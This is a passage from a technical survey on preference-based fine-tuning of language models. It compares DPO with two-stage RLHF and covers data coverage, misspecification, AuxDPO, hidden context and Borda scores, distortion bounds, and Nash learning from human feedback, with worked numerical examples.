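| Summaries, 2.8B: KL from the reference policy | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Chat: MT-Bench average, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

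Before this training, the Llama model scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval and 8.10 on MT-Bench, so HyPO kept the MT-Bench score from falling but did not raise it. HyPO also had a length penalty in the chat experiment, which makes its results there harder to attribute to the KL term alone. Generating responses during training is slow, and the chat run took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO. HyPO's summaries still won less often than those of models trained with PPO, and Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not explain everything that on-policy reinforcement learning adds.

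### An experiment with identical coverage

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the coverage explanation directly. They trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, both offline and online. Offline training used a fixed dataset of labelled pairs. In online training, the policy generated new pairs as it learned, and a preference model fitted to that dataset labelled them. Online training produced better policies on all four datasets.

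They then saved every pair from the online run, shuffled the order, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy was therefore trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, with the same overall pair proportions. It did barely better than ordinary offline training on three datasets, but came close to the online result on the fourth, which was from Chatbot Arena.

The full set of compared responses therefore can't explain most of the gap. The order of the pairs also mattered, although a little shuffling did no harm. Online training compares responses from the current policy, while the shuffled dataset mixes in pairs from much earlier or later policies.

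### Later refinements

Song and colleagues suspected that a KL penalty is too weak for two-stage RLHF to succeed when the data cover only the optimal policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replaced it with a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on

C^π = the average of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over responses y drawn from π

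This average uses the ratio itself, not its logarithm, so C^π is about 100 million for the policy that raised a one-in-ten-billion response to 10%, even though the KL divergence was only about 2. The paper's algorithm, χPO, differs from DPO mainly in one line, which uses the ratio plus its logarithm instead of the logarithm alone. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to roughly 22,000 times as likely, compared with about 11 times under the new penalty.

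Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and that the number of pairs it needs grows with that policy's C^π. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the class.

Another refinement measures the coverage of features instead of individual responses. When responses share parameters, comparisons among some of them can give information about others. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses whose reward was a linear function of 16 features. They trained a policy with DPO only on comparisons among 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. DPO still raised the best response's probability, because the comparisons were enough to identify which features were valuable. In another simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the uncompared responses, although the data contained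 no evidence about their quality.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define feature coverage as the smallest C for which

V(π*) ⪯ C · V(π)

Here V is the covariance matrix of a policy's response features, π* is the optimal policy and π is the policy that generates the data. The symbol ⪯ means that in every direction of feature space, the variance of π*'s response features is at most C times that of π's.

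Coverage can also change during training. In on-policy DPO, a large enough first batch moves the policy closer to π*, so the next batch covers π* better. Reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of C · ln(1/ε) pairs, while an offline method, restricted to pairs from the original policy, needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. By these formulas, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes twice as many pairs on-policy and a hundred times as many offline.

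Each paper assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the objective it studies. Kim and colleagues note that without this assumption their results have an extra error term.

### Groups of responses never compared with each other

A dataset can cover every response without determining how they rank. Suppose a prompt has two short answers, A and B, with true rewards of 1 and 0, and two long answers, C and D, with true rewards of 3 and 2. The reference policy gives each answer a 25% probability, so the global coverage constant is at most 4. The developers compare A with B and C with D, but never a short answer with a long one.

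The better answer wins 73% of the comparisons in each pair. With β = 1, a policy fits these labels perfectly if it makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, and C 2.7 times as likely as D. The labels don't constrain how the policy divides probability between short and long answers.

| Probability on short answers | A | B | C | D | Average DPO loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.8% | 24.2% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 0.58 | 0.93 |
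| 50% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 12% (optimal) | 8.7% | 3.2% | 64.4% | 23.7% | 0.58 | 2.49 |

If each answer had its own parameter, gradient training would leave the split at 50%, because it would raise A and C equally and lower B and D equally. In a network with shared parameters, what the model learned from other prompts could push the split either way.

A separate reward model has the same gap. With β = 0.1, an accidental offset of 0.5 in its scores for both long answers would change the optimised policy's odds of giving a long answer rather than a short one by a factor of about 150.

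This doesn't contradict the theorem that global coverage is enough for DPO. Song and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, which would produce some comparisons between short and long answers. The pairing rule here excludes those comparisons. Adding a few would fix the problem. For example, 100 comparisons of A with C would estimate their reward difference of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3.

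### Good coverage and a wrong policy

The reversal in the three-response example happens even though comparisons link all the responses. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference policy does. Gopalan and colleagues point out that global coverage therefore holds with C = 3, and conclude that global coverage does not guarantee that DPO reaches the optimal policy.

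Song and colleagues' theorem still holds because its bound multiplies the coverage constant by the error of the learned reward. They assume this error is small on the data distribution, and they cite a result in which it shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows. The error can shrink to zero only if the reward class contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt; if the class is misspecified, the error stays above some positive level however many pairs are collected.

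The floor is high in the three-response example. Even after adding the most favourable constant, no setting of the single parameter brings the mean squared error below 0.50. When 80% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO's error is 0.94 with β = 1. Treating all three responses as equally good would give an error of 0.67, so training has made the reward estimate worse than having none. Putting 0.94 into the inequality in Song and colleagues' proof gives a maximum shortfall of 4.1, which is true but useless when the rewards span only 2 points. The actual shortfall is 0.43. (These are new calculations from the two papers' formulas.)

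Coverage limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. It does not make the initial error small, and when the model is misspecified, the pair proportions help determine the size of that error.

### Checking a dataset

If a prompt has several responses, a developer can draw a line between each pair that labelers compared and see whether the lines connect all the responses. This works for a dataset of full rankings but reveals little when each prompt has just one pair. It is then more useful to group responses across prompts, for example by length, format, source model or whether the response refuses the request. A table of comparison counts within and between groups shows whether any groups were never compared with each other.

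For features that are harder to name, the theory suggests a matrix. Xiong and colleagues represent each response y as a vector of features φ(y), which in practice could be a hidden vector from the model, and compute

Σ = λI + Σ_pairs (φ(a) − φ(b)) (φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ

where a and b are the two responses in a pair, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. For a new pair whose features differ by v, the quantity √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) indicates how uncertain the reward difference is. The calculation uses no labels, so a developer can run it before paying for any.

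In the example with short and long answers, suppose one feature separates A and C from B and D, and another marks long answers. After 10,000 comparisons within the short and long groups, with λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.01 for A against B but 1 for A against C. Adding 100 comparisons of A with C reduces the uncertainty for that pair to 0.1. The matrix shows the missing link between the groups because it is built from differences between paired responses. A matrix built from the features of individual responses would not show it, because those features vary in length even when no pair does.

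A developer should also sample from the trained policy, estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy, and check the samples for kinds of response that are rare or absent in the dataset. Sampling can reveal poor coverage but can't prove global coverage, because that depends on the largest ratio over all responses, including those too rare to turn up in a sample.

None of these checks shows whether the pair proportions will distort the result. The proportions are easy to read from the counts, but their effect depends on which win rates the network cannot fit. In the three-response example, the policy's single parameter corresponds to one feature, with values 1, −1 and 0. With 10,000 comparisons, the matrix gives an uncertainty of 0.007 per unit of that feature under equal shares and 0.009 under the 10/10/80 split. Both datasets would pass, and both give precise estimates of α, but training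 with equal shares makes the best response more likely, while training with the 10/10/80 split makes it less likely.

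## Two ways to reduce the dependence: a separate reward model and AuxDPO

In two-stage RLHF, pair proportions matter only during reward model training. If the reward model can represent the true reward and chains of comparisons link all the responses, it will learn the true reward from unlimited data, whatever the proportions. The policy step then uses the policy's own samples to find the best policy the network can express. DPO has no separate reward model, so any limit on the policy also limits the reward.

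In the three-response example, a reward model with a separate score for each response would learn scores of 1, 2 and 0, up to a constant, from either equal shares or the 10/10/80 split. With finite data, the split would still affect precision. From 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference between the scores of responses 2 and 1 would be 0.11 with equal shares and 0.18 with the 10/10/80 split. The true difference is 1, so the model would almost certainly score response 2 above response 1 in both cases.

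An accurate reward model also prevents the fall in average reward that DPO can cause. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so any policy that scores at least as well on the penalised objective must have at least as high an average reward.

### The policy step when β is large

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy and the best policy has a simple formula, which Gopalan and colleagues derive. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, and let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y) at the reference policy, which shows how each parameter affects the probability of response y. For a small Δ,

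average reward ≈ constant + Δ · E₀[r(y) g(y)]

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ,  where F = E₀[g(y) g(y)ᵀ]

E₀ is an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the reference policy, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy. Subtracting β times the penalty from the reward and setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = (1/β) F⁻¹ E₀[r(y) g(y)]

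If F has no inverse, the formula uses a pseudo-inverse. The step is a natural-gradient step. An ordinary gradient step would follow E₀[r(y) g(y)] directly, while F⁻¹ rescales it so that the size of the step reflects the change in the policy's probabilities. The formula contains no comparison counts.

In the three-response example, g is 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses, and each has a reference probability of one third. This gives

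E₀[r g] = (1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1/3

F = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3

so θ = −0.5/β, and α = βθ = −0.5. The best response gains probability whatever the pair proportions, whereas DPO can give any α between −2 and 1.

A least-squares fit gives the same answer. Near the reference policy, RLHF picks the representable reward with the smallest squared error, weighting each response by its reference probability. DPO weights its errors by comparison counts. When the pairs have equal shares of the comparisons, the two methods nearly agree. DPO gives −0.426 instead of RLHF's −0.5 because the logistic function flattens for large reward differences. If the function were a straight line, DPO would also give exactly −0.5.

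With a smaller β, the policy moves further and the approximation is no longer accurate. Solving the example exactly for β = 1 gives an α of about −1.0, a 66% probability for the best response and an expected reward of 1.42. DPO with equal shares gives the best response a probability of 48% and has an expected reward of 1.17.

### When the reward model is also limited

Shi and colleagues compare DPO and two-stage RLHF for each combination of realizable and misspecified models. They assume unlimited data, exact optimisation and pairs drawn from the reference policy, and they judge each policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

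| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can express the optimal policy | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can fall short |
| Policy network cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can fall short | Either can win |

The proofs of both one-sided results use three responses, two equally good and one bad. In the first case, the policy network forces the bad response's implicit reward to be halfway between the other two. DPO leaves the policy at the reference because the labels favour each good response equally, so their effects cancel. RLHF learns the right rewards and moves the policy towards one of the good responses, which makes the bad one less likely. In a version with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and β = 1, the policy's value is 9.9 under RLHF and 8.0 under DPO. Online DPO doesn't close this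 gap even with PILAF, a specially designed sampling scheme.

The problem in that example arises partly because the data is balanced. If labelers compared the bad response with one good response more often than with the other, the effects of these comparisons would no longer cancel out, and DPO would also make the bad response less likely.

In the other case, only the reward model is restricted. The fitted reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, whereas DPO reaches the optimum.

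A misspecified reward model therefore brings back the dependence on pair proportions. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, so it also compromises according to the pair counts. If the reward model in the three-response example could only give scores of the form (a, −a, 0), it would make the same error as DPO under the 10/10/80 split, and even an unrestricted policy trained on its scores would end up as the reversed policy.

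If both models are misspecified but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO learn the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can do better than both. They use rewards of 24, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and the same kind of one-parameter policy, limited so that response 1 can be at most about 55 times as likely as response 2. The best response ends up with a probability of 59% when the pairs come from the uniform reference policy, and 87%, the most the policy allows, when they come from the current policy. Both runs use the same true reward and network, so the difference comes from which pairs the labelers see.

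The policy can fit the comparisons of responses 2 and 3 only by making response 2 more likely than response 1, which is the wrong direction. As online training makes response 2 rarer, these comparisons fall from a third of the data to less than 2%, so they influence the fit less.

When both models are misspecified and one is more flexible than the other, either method can perform better. In one construction, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF slightly worse because the reward model learns twice the true reward difference, which moves the policy too far. RLHF's advantage depends on an accurate reward model, and training a separate one does not guarantee accuracy.

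*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a similar pattern for noisy labels. If a fraction γ of labels are random, the error is of order γ with DPO and of order γ² with a sufficiently capable reward model. If the reward model is too small, both methods degrade at comparable rates.

### Why a reward model may be easier to learn

A reward model only has to score finished responses. A language model chooses one token at a time, so the optimal policy also has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. Shi and colleagues write this value as

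q(token) = β log E₀[exp(q(next token)/β)]

until the last token, where q equals the reward of the whole response. The average is over the next tokens that the reference policy might produce. A simple rule for scoring complete answers can therefore become a complicated rule for choosing each word. They argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, and that this helps explain why small reward models can work acceptably with much larger policies.

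Even when both models are realizable, learning the simpler target can take less data. For a task with two-token responses whose reward depends mainly on k out of d features, they prove that a reward model fitted to use only a few features has an error of order k log d / n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 1,000 features and 10 relevant ones, the numerator is about 69 for the reward model and 1,000 for DPO, ignoring constants.

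### Experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They then trained policies on 10,000 prompts with RLHF and online DPO, evaluated them on 2,000 other prompts, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They restricted a policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and a reward model by training only its last block and final linear layer.

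| Policy | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | True reward | RLHF had a clear advantage when rewards were scaled up |
| Half frozen | True reward | RLHF won |
| Fully trained | Restricted | Online DPO won |
| Half frozen | Restricted | Online DPO won |

Either result in the last row would be consistent with the theory. Shi and colleagues attribute RLHF's worse result there to a very weak reward model. In the first row, they tried reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4. Larger scales widen the gap between online DPO's loss function and the objective it approximates.

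The runs labelled "true reward" skipped reward learning. They show that RLHF can make better use of a restricted policy when the reward is right, but not whether a reward model would recover that reward from skewed comparisons. Online DPO's pair proportions also changed as its policy changed, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the proportions.

In a separate experiment, the team trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 labelled pairs, using one set of labels for safety and another for overall quality. With fewer pairs, the reward models learned the reward better than DPO did for both sets of labels, as expected from the analysis of data efficiency.

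### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the modification proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, keeps DPO's single stage and adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss becomes

−log σ( r̂(w) − r̂(l) + δ(w) − δ(l) )

The offsets give the model a way to explain preferences that the policy cannot represent. Without a constraint they could explain all the preferences, and the policy would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore requires

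E₀[δ(y) g(y)] = 0

This is called a null-space constraint. The local RLHF formula depends on the reward only through E₀[r(y) g(y)], so offsets that meet the constraint don't change the RLHF solution when added to the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues also show that, near the reference policy, every reward is the sum of a reward the policy can represent and a set of allowed offsets. A model with both is therefore no longer misspecified and can fit every win rate exactly.

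In the three-response example the constraint requires responses 1 and 2 to have equal offsets. The true reward then splits as

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

where the first part is the policy's implicit reward with α = −0.5 and the second contains the offsets. No other α fits all three win rates. Since every error is zero, the counts have nothing to trade off.

In the simulations too, AuxDPO's result did not depend on the proportions. It gave θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20 both with 10 comparisons of each pair and with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons of the three pairs. But those simulations correspond to β = 1, where the exact RLHF solution has an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moved the policy only about half as far as exact RLHF would have, because its guarantee applies when β is large.

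The same limitation affects Shi and colleagues' example with two equally good responses. The rewards in that example, 12, 12 and 0, already satisfy the offset constraint, so the offsets can account for all the preferences and AuxDPO leaves the policy at the reference. Full RLHF does better there because it can take a large step in either direction, which the local formula doesn't capture.

### Approximating the constraint in large models

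A real dataset contains only some of the possible responses, so AuxDPO trains two offsets for each of its n pairs. If few parameters are trainable, it can calculate the allowed offsets directly. For larger models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the strict constraint with a penalty:

λ · ‖ (1/2n) Σ [δ(w) g(w) + δ(l) g(l)] ‖²

They apply it to one batch at a time, because storing a gradient of billions of numbers for every response would be impractical. In their runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, most of the GPUs used 82 GiB of memory with AuxDPO, compared with 29 GiB with DPO.

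The batch version departs from the theory. With a handful of responses and eight billion parameters, the gradients will almost always be linearly independent, so only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly. To keep the offsets from shrinking to zero, Gopalan and colleagues add a small term that rewards larger ones, so the constraint holds only approximately. If the gradients were independent across the whole dataset, the policy could already match all of its win rates with small parameter changes, and in theory AuxDPO would have nothing to correct on those pairs.

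The penalty also averages over responses in the dataset, whereas the theory averages over those from the reference policy. The two match if the developers drew their pairs from the reference policy, but a reused dataset may have a very different mix. In the three-response example with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons, response 2 appears 10 times and each of the others 55 times. If these frequencies replaced the reference probabilities in the constraint, α would be undetermined, because for every value of α, some allowed offsets would fit the labels. The correct result in the simulation therefore does not show that AuxDPO would be insensitive to proportions in a reused dataset.

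### Benchmark results

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, using two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, and they paired the correct answer with a wrong one. In one setting they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest, and in the other they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmark.

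The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the untrained model. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher.

| Model and test | UltraFeedback training: DPO | UltraFeedback training: AuxDPO | Benchmark training: DPO | Benchmark training: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 8.2 | 14.3 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 14.3 | 32.4 | 56.0 | 66.7 |
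| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 6.3 | 12.5 | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 14.1 | 43.3 | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 11.3 | 22.2 | 53.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | −8.2 | 18.4 | 55.1 | 65.3 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. It also usually beat the DPO variants IPO and DPOP, although IPO did better for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training, with a gain of 14.6%.

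In another test, Llama 3.1 8B generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Before preference training, it answered 25.37% correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.06% with DPO, 31.73% with IPO, 32.64% with DPOP and 39.26% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO improved accuracy in all ten subjects reported in detail, while DPO reduced it in five, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with DPO reaching 46.60% and AuxDPO 51.95%.

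Runs with fewer trainable parameters come closer to testing the role of misspecification. The team trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the layers, repeating each configuration with 20 random seeds. For the benchmark-training setting, they also tried training only the last layer, or only a small low-rank adapter (a set of extra weights) added to that layer. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters but gained little beyond 75%. AuxDPO often beat DPO at the same size, and its advantage was clear in the two smallest configurations, as one would expect if it compensates for a lack of capacity. But AuxDPO also had a sizeable advantage in the table's results, which come from full fine-tuning. Either those models were also misspecified or the offsets help for another reason, perhaps by absorbing noise in individual labels.

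None of these experiments varies the pair proportions. They show that a method designed to correct misspecification improves the results, which is only indirect support for the diagnosis of DPO. A direct test would train DPO and AuxDPO on the same responses and win rates at several proportions, then check whether AuxDPO's policies vary less across proportions than DPO's. Adding two-stage RLHF with reward models of different sizes would show how accurate a separate reward model has to be before the proportions stop mattering.

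Other work from 2026 supports AuxDPO's criticism of DPO more directly than its proposed fix. Shi and colleagues list the AuxDPO paper among several concurrent papers showing that DPO is not an ideal way to estimate rewards. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) also analyses when DPO's guarantees hold, and proposes a constrained alternative, CPO, that achieves state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks.

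## When users disagree: one score for a mixed population

Disagreement among users can also cause misspecification, because their pooled win rates may not fit any single set of scores. In that case, neither a larger network nor a separate reward model helps, so the fitted reward is still a compromise that depends on the proportions of compared pairs.

### The fitted reward follows the Borda score

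Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not available to the reward model, most obviously the labeler's identity. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score, named after a voting rule, is the average rate at which it wins against the responses it is compared with.

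The result follows from the slope of the loss. Suppose every response has its own adjustable score. At the minimum, each response x satisfies

Σ n(x,y) · q(x,y) = Σ n(x,y) · p(x,y)

where the sums run over the other responses y, n is the number of comparisons, p the true win rate of x over y and q the rate that the scores predict. Each response's predicted number of wins therefore equals its actual number of wins. The prediction for every individual pair can still be wrong, as long as the totals come out right.

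Now suppose that the developers draw both members of a pair independently from a sampling distribution μ. The count n(x,y) is then proportional to μ(x)μ(y), and the condition becomes

Σ μ(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ μ(y) · p(x,y)

with y now running over all responses and p(x,x) set to one half. The right-hand side is the Borda score of x. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

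Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely, which gives all opponents the same weight. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the weighted version, in which a win over a frequently sampled response counts for more than a win over a rare one.

If users choose without error, the Borda score of a response x is also its average percentile across users. A user's percentile for x is the share of sampled responses that the user likes less than x, counting ties as half. This percentile depends on the pool of responses, so a different pool can produce a different ranking from the same users.

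### A ranking that flips at two-thirds

Take three responses with these pooled win rates:

- a beats b 60% of the time
- a beats c 35% of the time
- b beats c 40% of the time

Three groups of users who almost always choose the response they like better would produce these rates. The first group, 35% of users, ranks the responses a, c, b. The second, 25%, ranks them c, a, b, and the third, 40%, ranks them b, c, a. The majority preferences are consistent, with c first, a second and b third. But the log odds around the cycle sum to about 0.62 instead of zero, so no reward fits all three rates.

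The Borda scores of a and b are

B(a) = 0.5μ(a) + 0.6μ(b) + 0.35μ(c)

B(b) = 0.4μ(a) + 0.5μ(b) + 0.4μ(c)

Since the three shares sum to 1, the difference simplifies to

B(a) − B(b) = 0.1 − 0.15μ(c)

Response a outranks b until c makes up two-thirds of the sampled responses. Above that share, b outranks a, even though no win rate has changed. This threshold doesn't depend on how a and b divide the rest.

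The table shows the fitted result when a and b have equal shares. Its third column gives the proportion of comparisons that are between a and b, leaving out draws of two identical responses.

| Sampling share of c | Borda scores of a, b and c | Comparisons of a with b | Predicted rate at which a beats b (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.483, 0.433, 0.583 | 33.3% | 55.1% |
| 66.7% | 0.417, 0.417, 0.542 | 11.1% | 50.0% |
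| 80% | 0.390, 0.410, 0.525 | 5.9% | 47.9% |
| 90% | 0.370, 0.405, 0.513 | 2.7% | 46.3% |

When c is common, the scores of a and b depend mainly on comparisons with c, and b does slightly better than a in those. Direct comparisons between a and b still favour a, but there are too few to outweigh this. Adding near-copies of c to the pool would have the same effect as sampling c more often.

Response c has the highest Borda score at every share, so the flip is harmless if the trained policy can produce c. The flip matters when the reference policy almost never writes c, perhaps because c came from a stronger model. The trained policy then mostly divides its probability between a and b. With β = 0.1, the reward fitted under equal shares multiplies the odds of a against b by almost 8, while the reward fitted with c at 80% divides them by about 2.3.

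### Majorities and strength of preference

A Borda score measures how often a response wins, which can differ from how much users value it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Because a comparison records only which response won, if 80% of users mark down responses that mention the grant, the reward model learns to avoid the subject, even though the loss to the other 20% may be far larger than the small convenience to the majority.

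They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Utility is the value of a response to one particular user. The proof covers users who choose without error. When users make random errors, the error rate carries some information about strength of preference. Gölz and colleagues study this case.

The Borda score does not always follow majorities either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can rank an option that beats every other one head-to-head below one of those it beats. Suppose 51% of users rank three responses x, y, z and the other 49% rank them y, z, x. Then 51% of users prefer x to each of the others, but y has the higher Borda score whenever z makes up more than 2% of the sampled responses. Many people would consider y the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last.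 The problem for a developer is that whether x or y wins depends on z's share of the samples, which may be an accident of data collection.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found effects of hidden context in a real dataset, HH-RLHF. Labelers chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but a reward model trained on all of them is not given the standard used for each. The team tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

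Their remedy predicts a range of scores for each response and judges the response by the low end, which penalises responses that the two standards would rate very differently. This lowered the 25.1% figure to 13.4% in the best case, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment varied the standard behind the labels but not the pair proportions, so it supports the general account of hidden context without testing the role of sampling.

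### Measuring the loss: distortion

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a population can lose in this way. In their model, each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

σ( s · (u(x) − u(y)) )

where s is the choice sharpness, which is the same for everyone. At s = 4.6, a user comparing a response of utility 1 with one of utility 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

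The distortion of a training method is the ratio

(highest average utility of any permitted policy) / (average utility of the learned policy)

at its worst over all possible populations, with unlimited comparisons. A policy is permitted if its KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a set limit. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may lose half the achievable utility.

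Some loss is unavoidable. If each user labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.34 at s = 4.6. Consider a population in which 19% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 81% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.1. At s = 4.6 these groups balance, and every pair of responses splits the labels 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the labels identifies it. Strong preferences are underweighted because the logistic function flattens: a utility gap ten times as large moves the win rate away from 50% by only about four times as much.

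Two-stage RLHF has higher distortion than this minimum. If there is no KL limit and the developers draw the two responses independently, its distortion is at most D(s)², or about 5.5 at s = 4.6, for any sampling distribution. For large s, it is at least roughly s, about twice the minimum. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF throughout this analysis, which assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities.

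### Sacrificing a rare comparison

With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in s. The proof uses a population like the one below, which has new numbers for s = 4.6.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Response a beats b in 70% of direct comparisons. Both usually lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (4.9% of the time compared with 4.6%), because the small minority almost always prefers b to c, which outweighs the majority's slight leaning towards a.

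Suppose c makes up 99% of the sampled responses, with a and b at 0.5% each. Then only about one comparison in 400 is between a and b. No reward fits all three win rates, so the fitted reward matches the two common pairs closely and the rare pair poorly, and b gets a higher score than a.

The reference policy produces a and b about equally often, and c so rarely that the KL limit prevents c from becoming common. RLHF can still shift probability freely between a and b, and it moves almost all of it to b. Average utility is then about 0.04 instead of 0.21.

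The factor grows quickly with s, because the minority can shrink in proportion to e^(−s) while a's average utility shrinks only in proportion to 1/s. At s = 10, the constants in Gölz and colleagues' proof give a minority of 0.045% and a loss by a factor of about 220. At that value of s, users would pick a worthless response over a perfect one only once in 22,000 comparisons, so the largest factors require people who hardly ever make mistakes.

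These are worst cases, built to make the method fail. They require one response to dominate the comparisons while being almost absent from the reference policy. A dataset reused from a much stronger model might partly fit this pattern, but the theorem doesn't show how often real datasets come close to it.

### Chains of slightly worse responses

If the developers don't draw the two responses independently, the loss has no upper bound, at any choice sharpness and even without a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a long chain of responses in which each one beats the one before it in more than half of comparisons, yet the average utility falls towards zero.

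The population has three equal groups, each with a utility of 1/3 for the first response. Each new response reduces to zero the utility of the group that had the highest utility for the previous response, and raises the utility of the other two groups by slightly less than half of that amount each. Two-thirds of users then mildly prefer the new response, and one-third strongly dislike it. Because the logistic function flattens at large utility differences, it again discounts the strong dislike, so the new response wins.

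At s = 4.6, the second response beats the first 50.7% of the time, although its average utility is lower (0.326 versus 0.333). Average utility falls to 0.27 by the fourth response. Comparing the first and fourth responses directly would reveal the decline, since the first wins 56% of the time. But if nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise at every step and the policy moves to the last response. With a long enough chain, the loss in average utility can be arbitrarily large.

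Independent sampling rules this out because any two common responses must also form a common pair, so distant responses get compared. Comparing each new model's answers only with its immediate predecessor's would produce a chain of this shape, although in practice a new model need not be worse than the one before it.

### Learning win rates instead of scores

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the compromise by not assigning scores. They train a preference model to predict, given a prompt and two responses, how often people prefer one response to the other. They then look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies.

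A reward model gives each response a single score, so a response's comparisons with c affect its standing against b. A preference model can store a separate win rate for each pair. Sampling a pair more often makes that estimate more precise but doesn't change the value it converges to. In the example with the two-thirds threshold, as long as all sampling shares are above zero, the method would choose c if it were available and otherwise a over b. In the population with the 4% minority, it would choose a.

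Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D(s), the lowest that any method can guarantee when each user labels one pair. The proof is short. Let ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s, the average slope of the logistic function between 0 and s. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(s(u − v)) − ½ ≤ s · (u/4 − ℓv)

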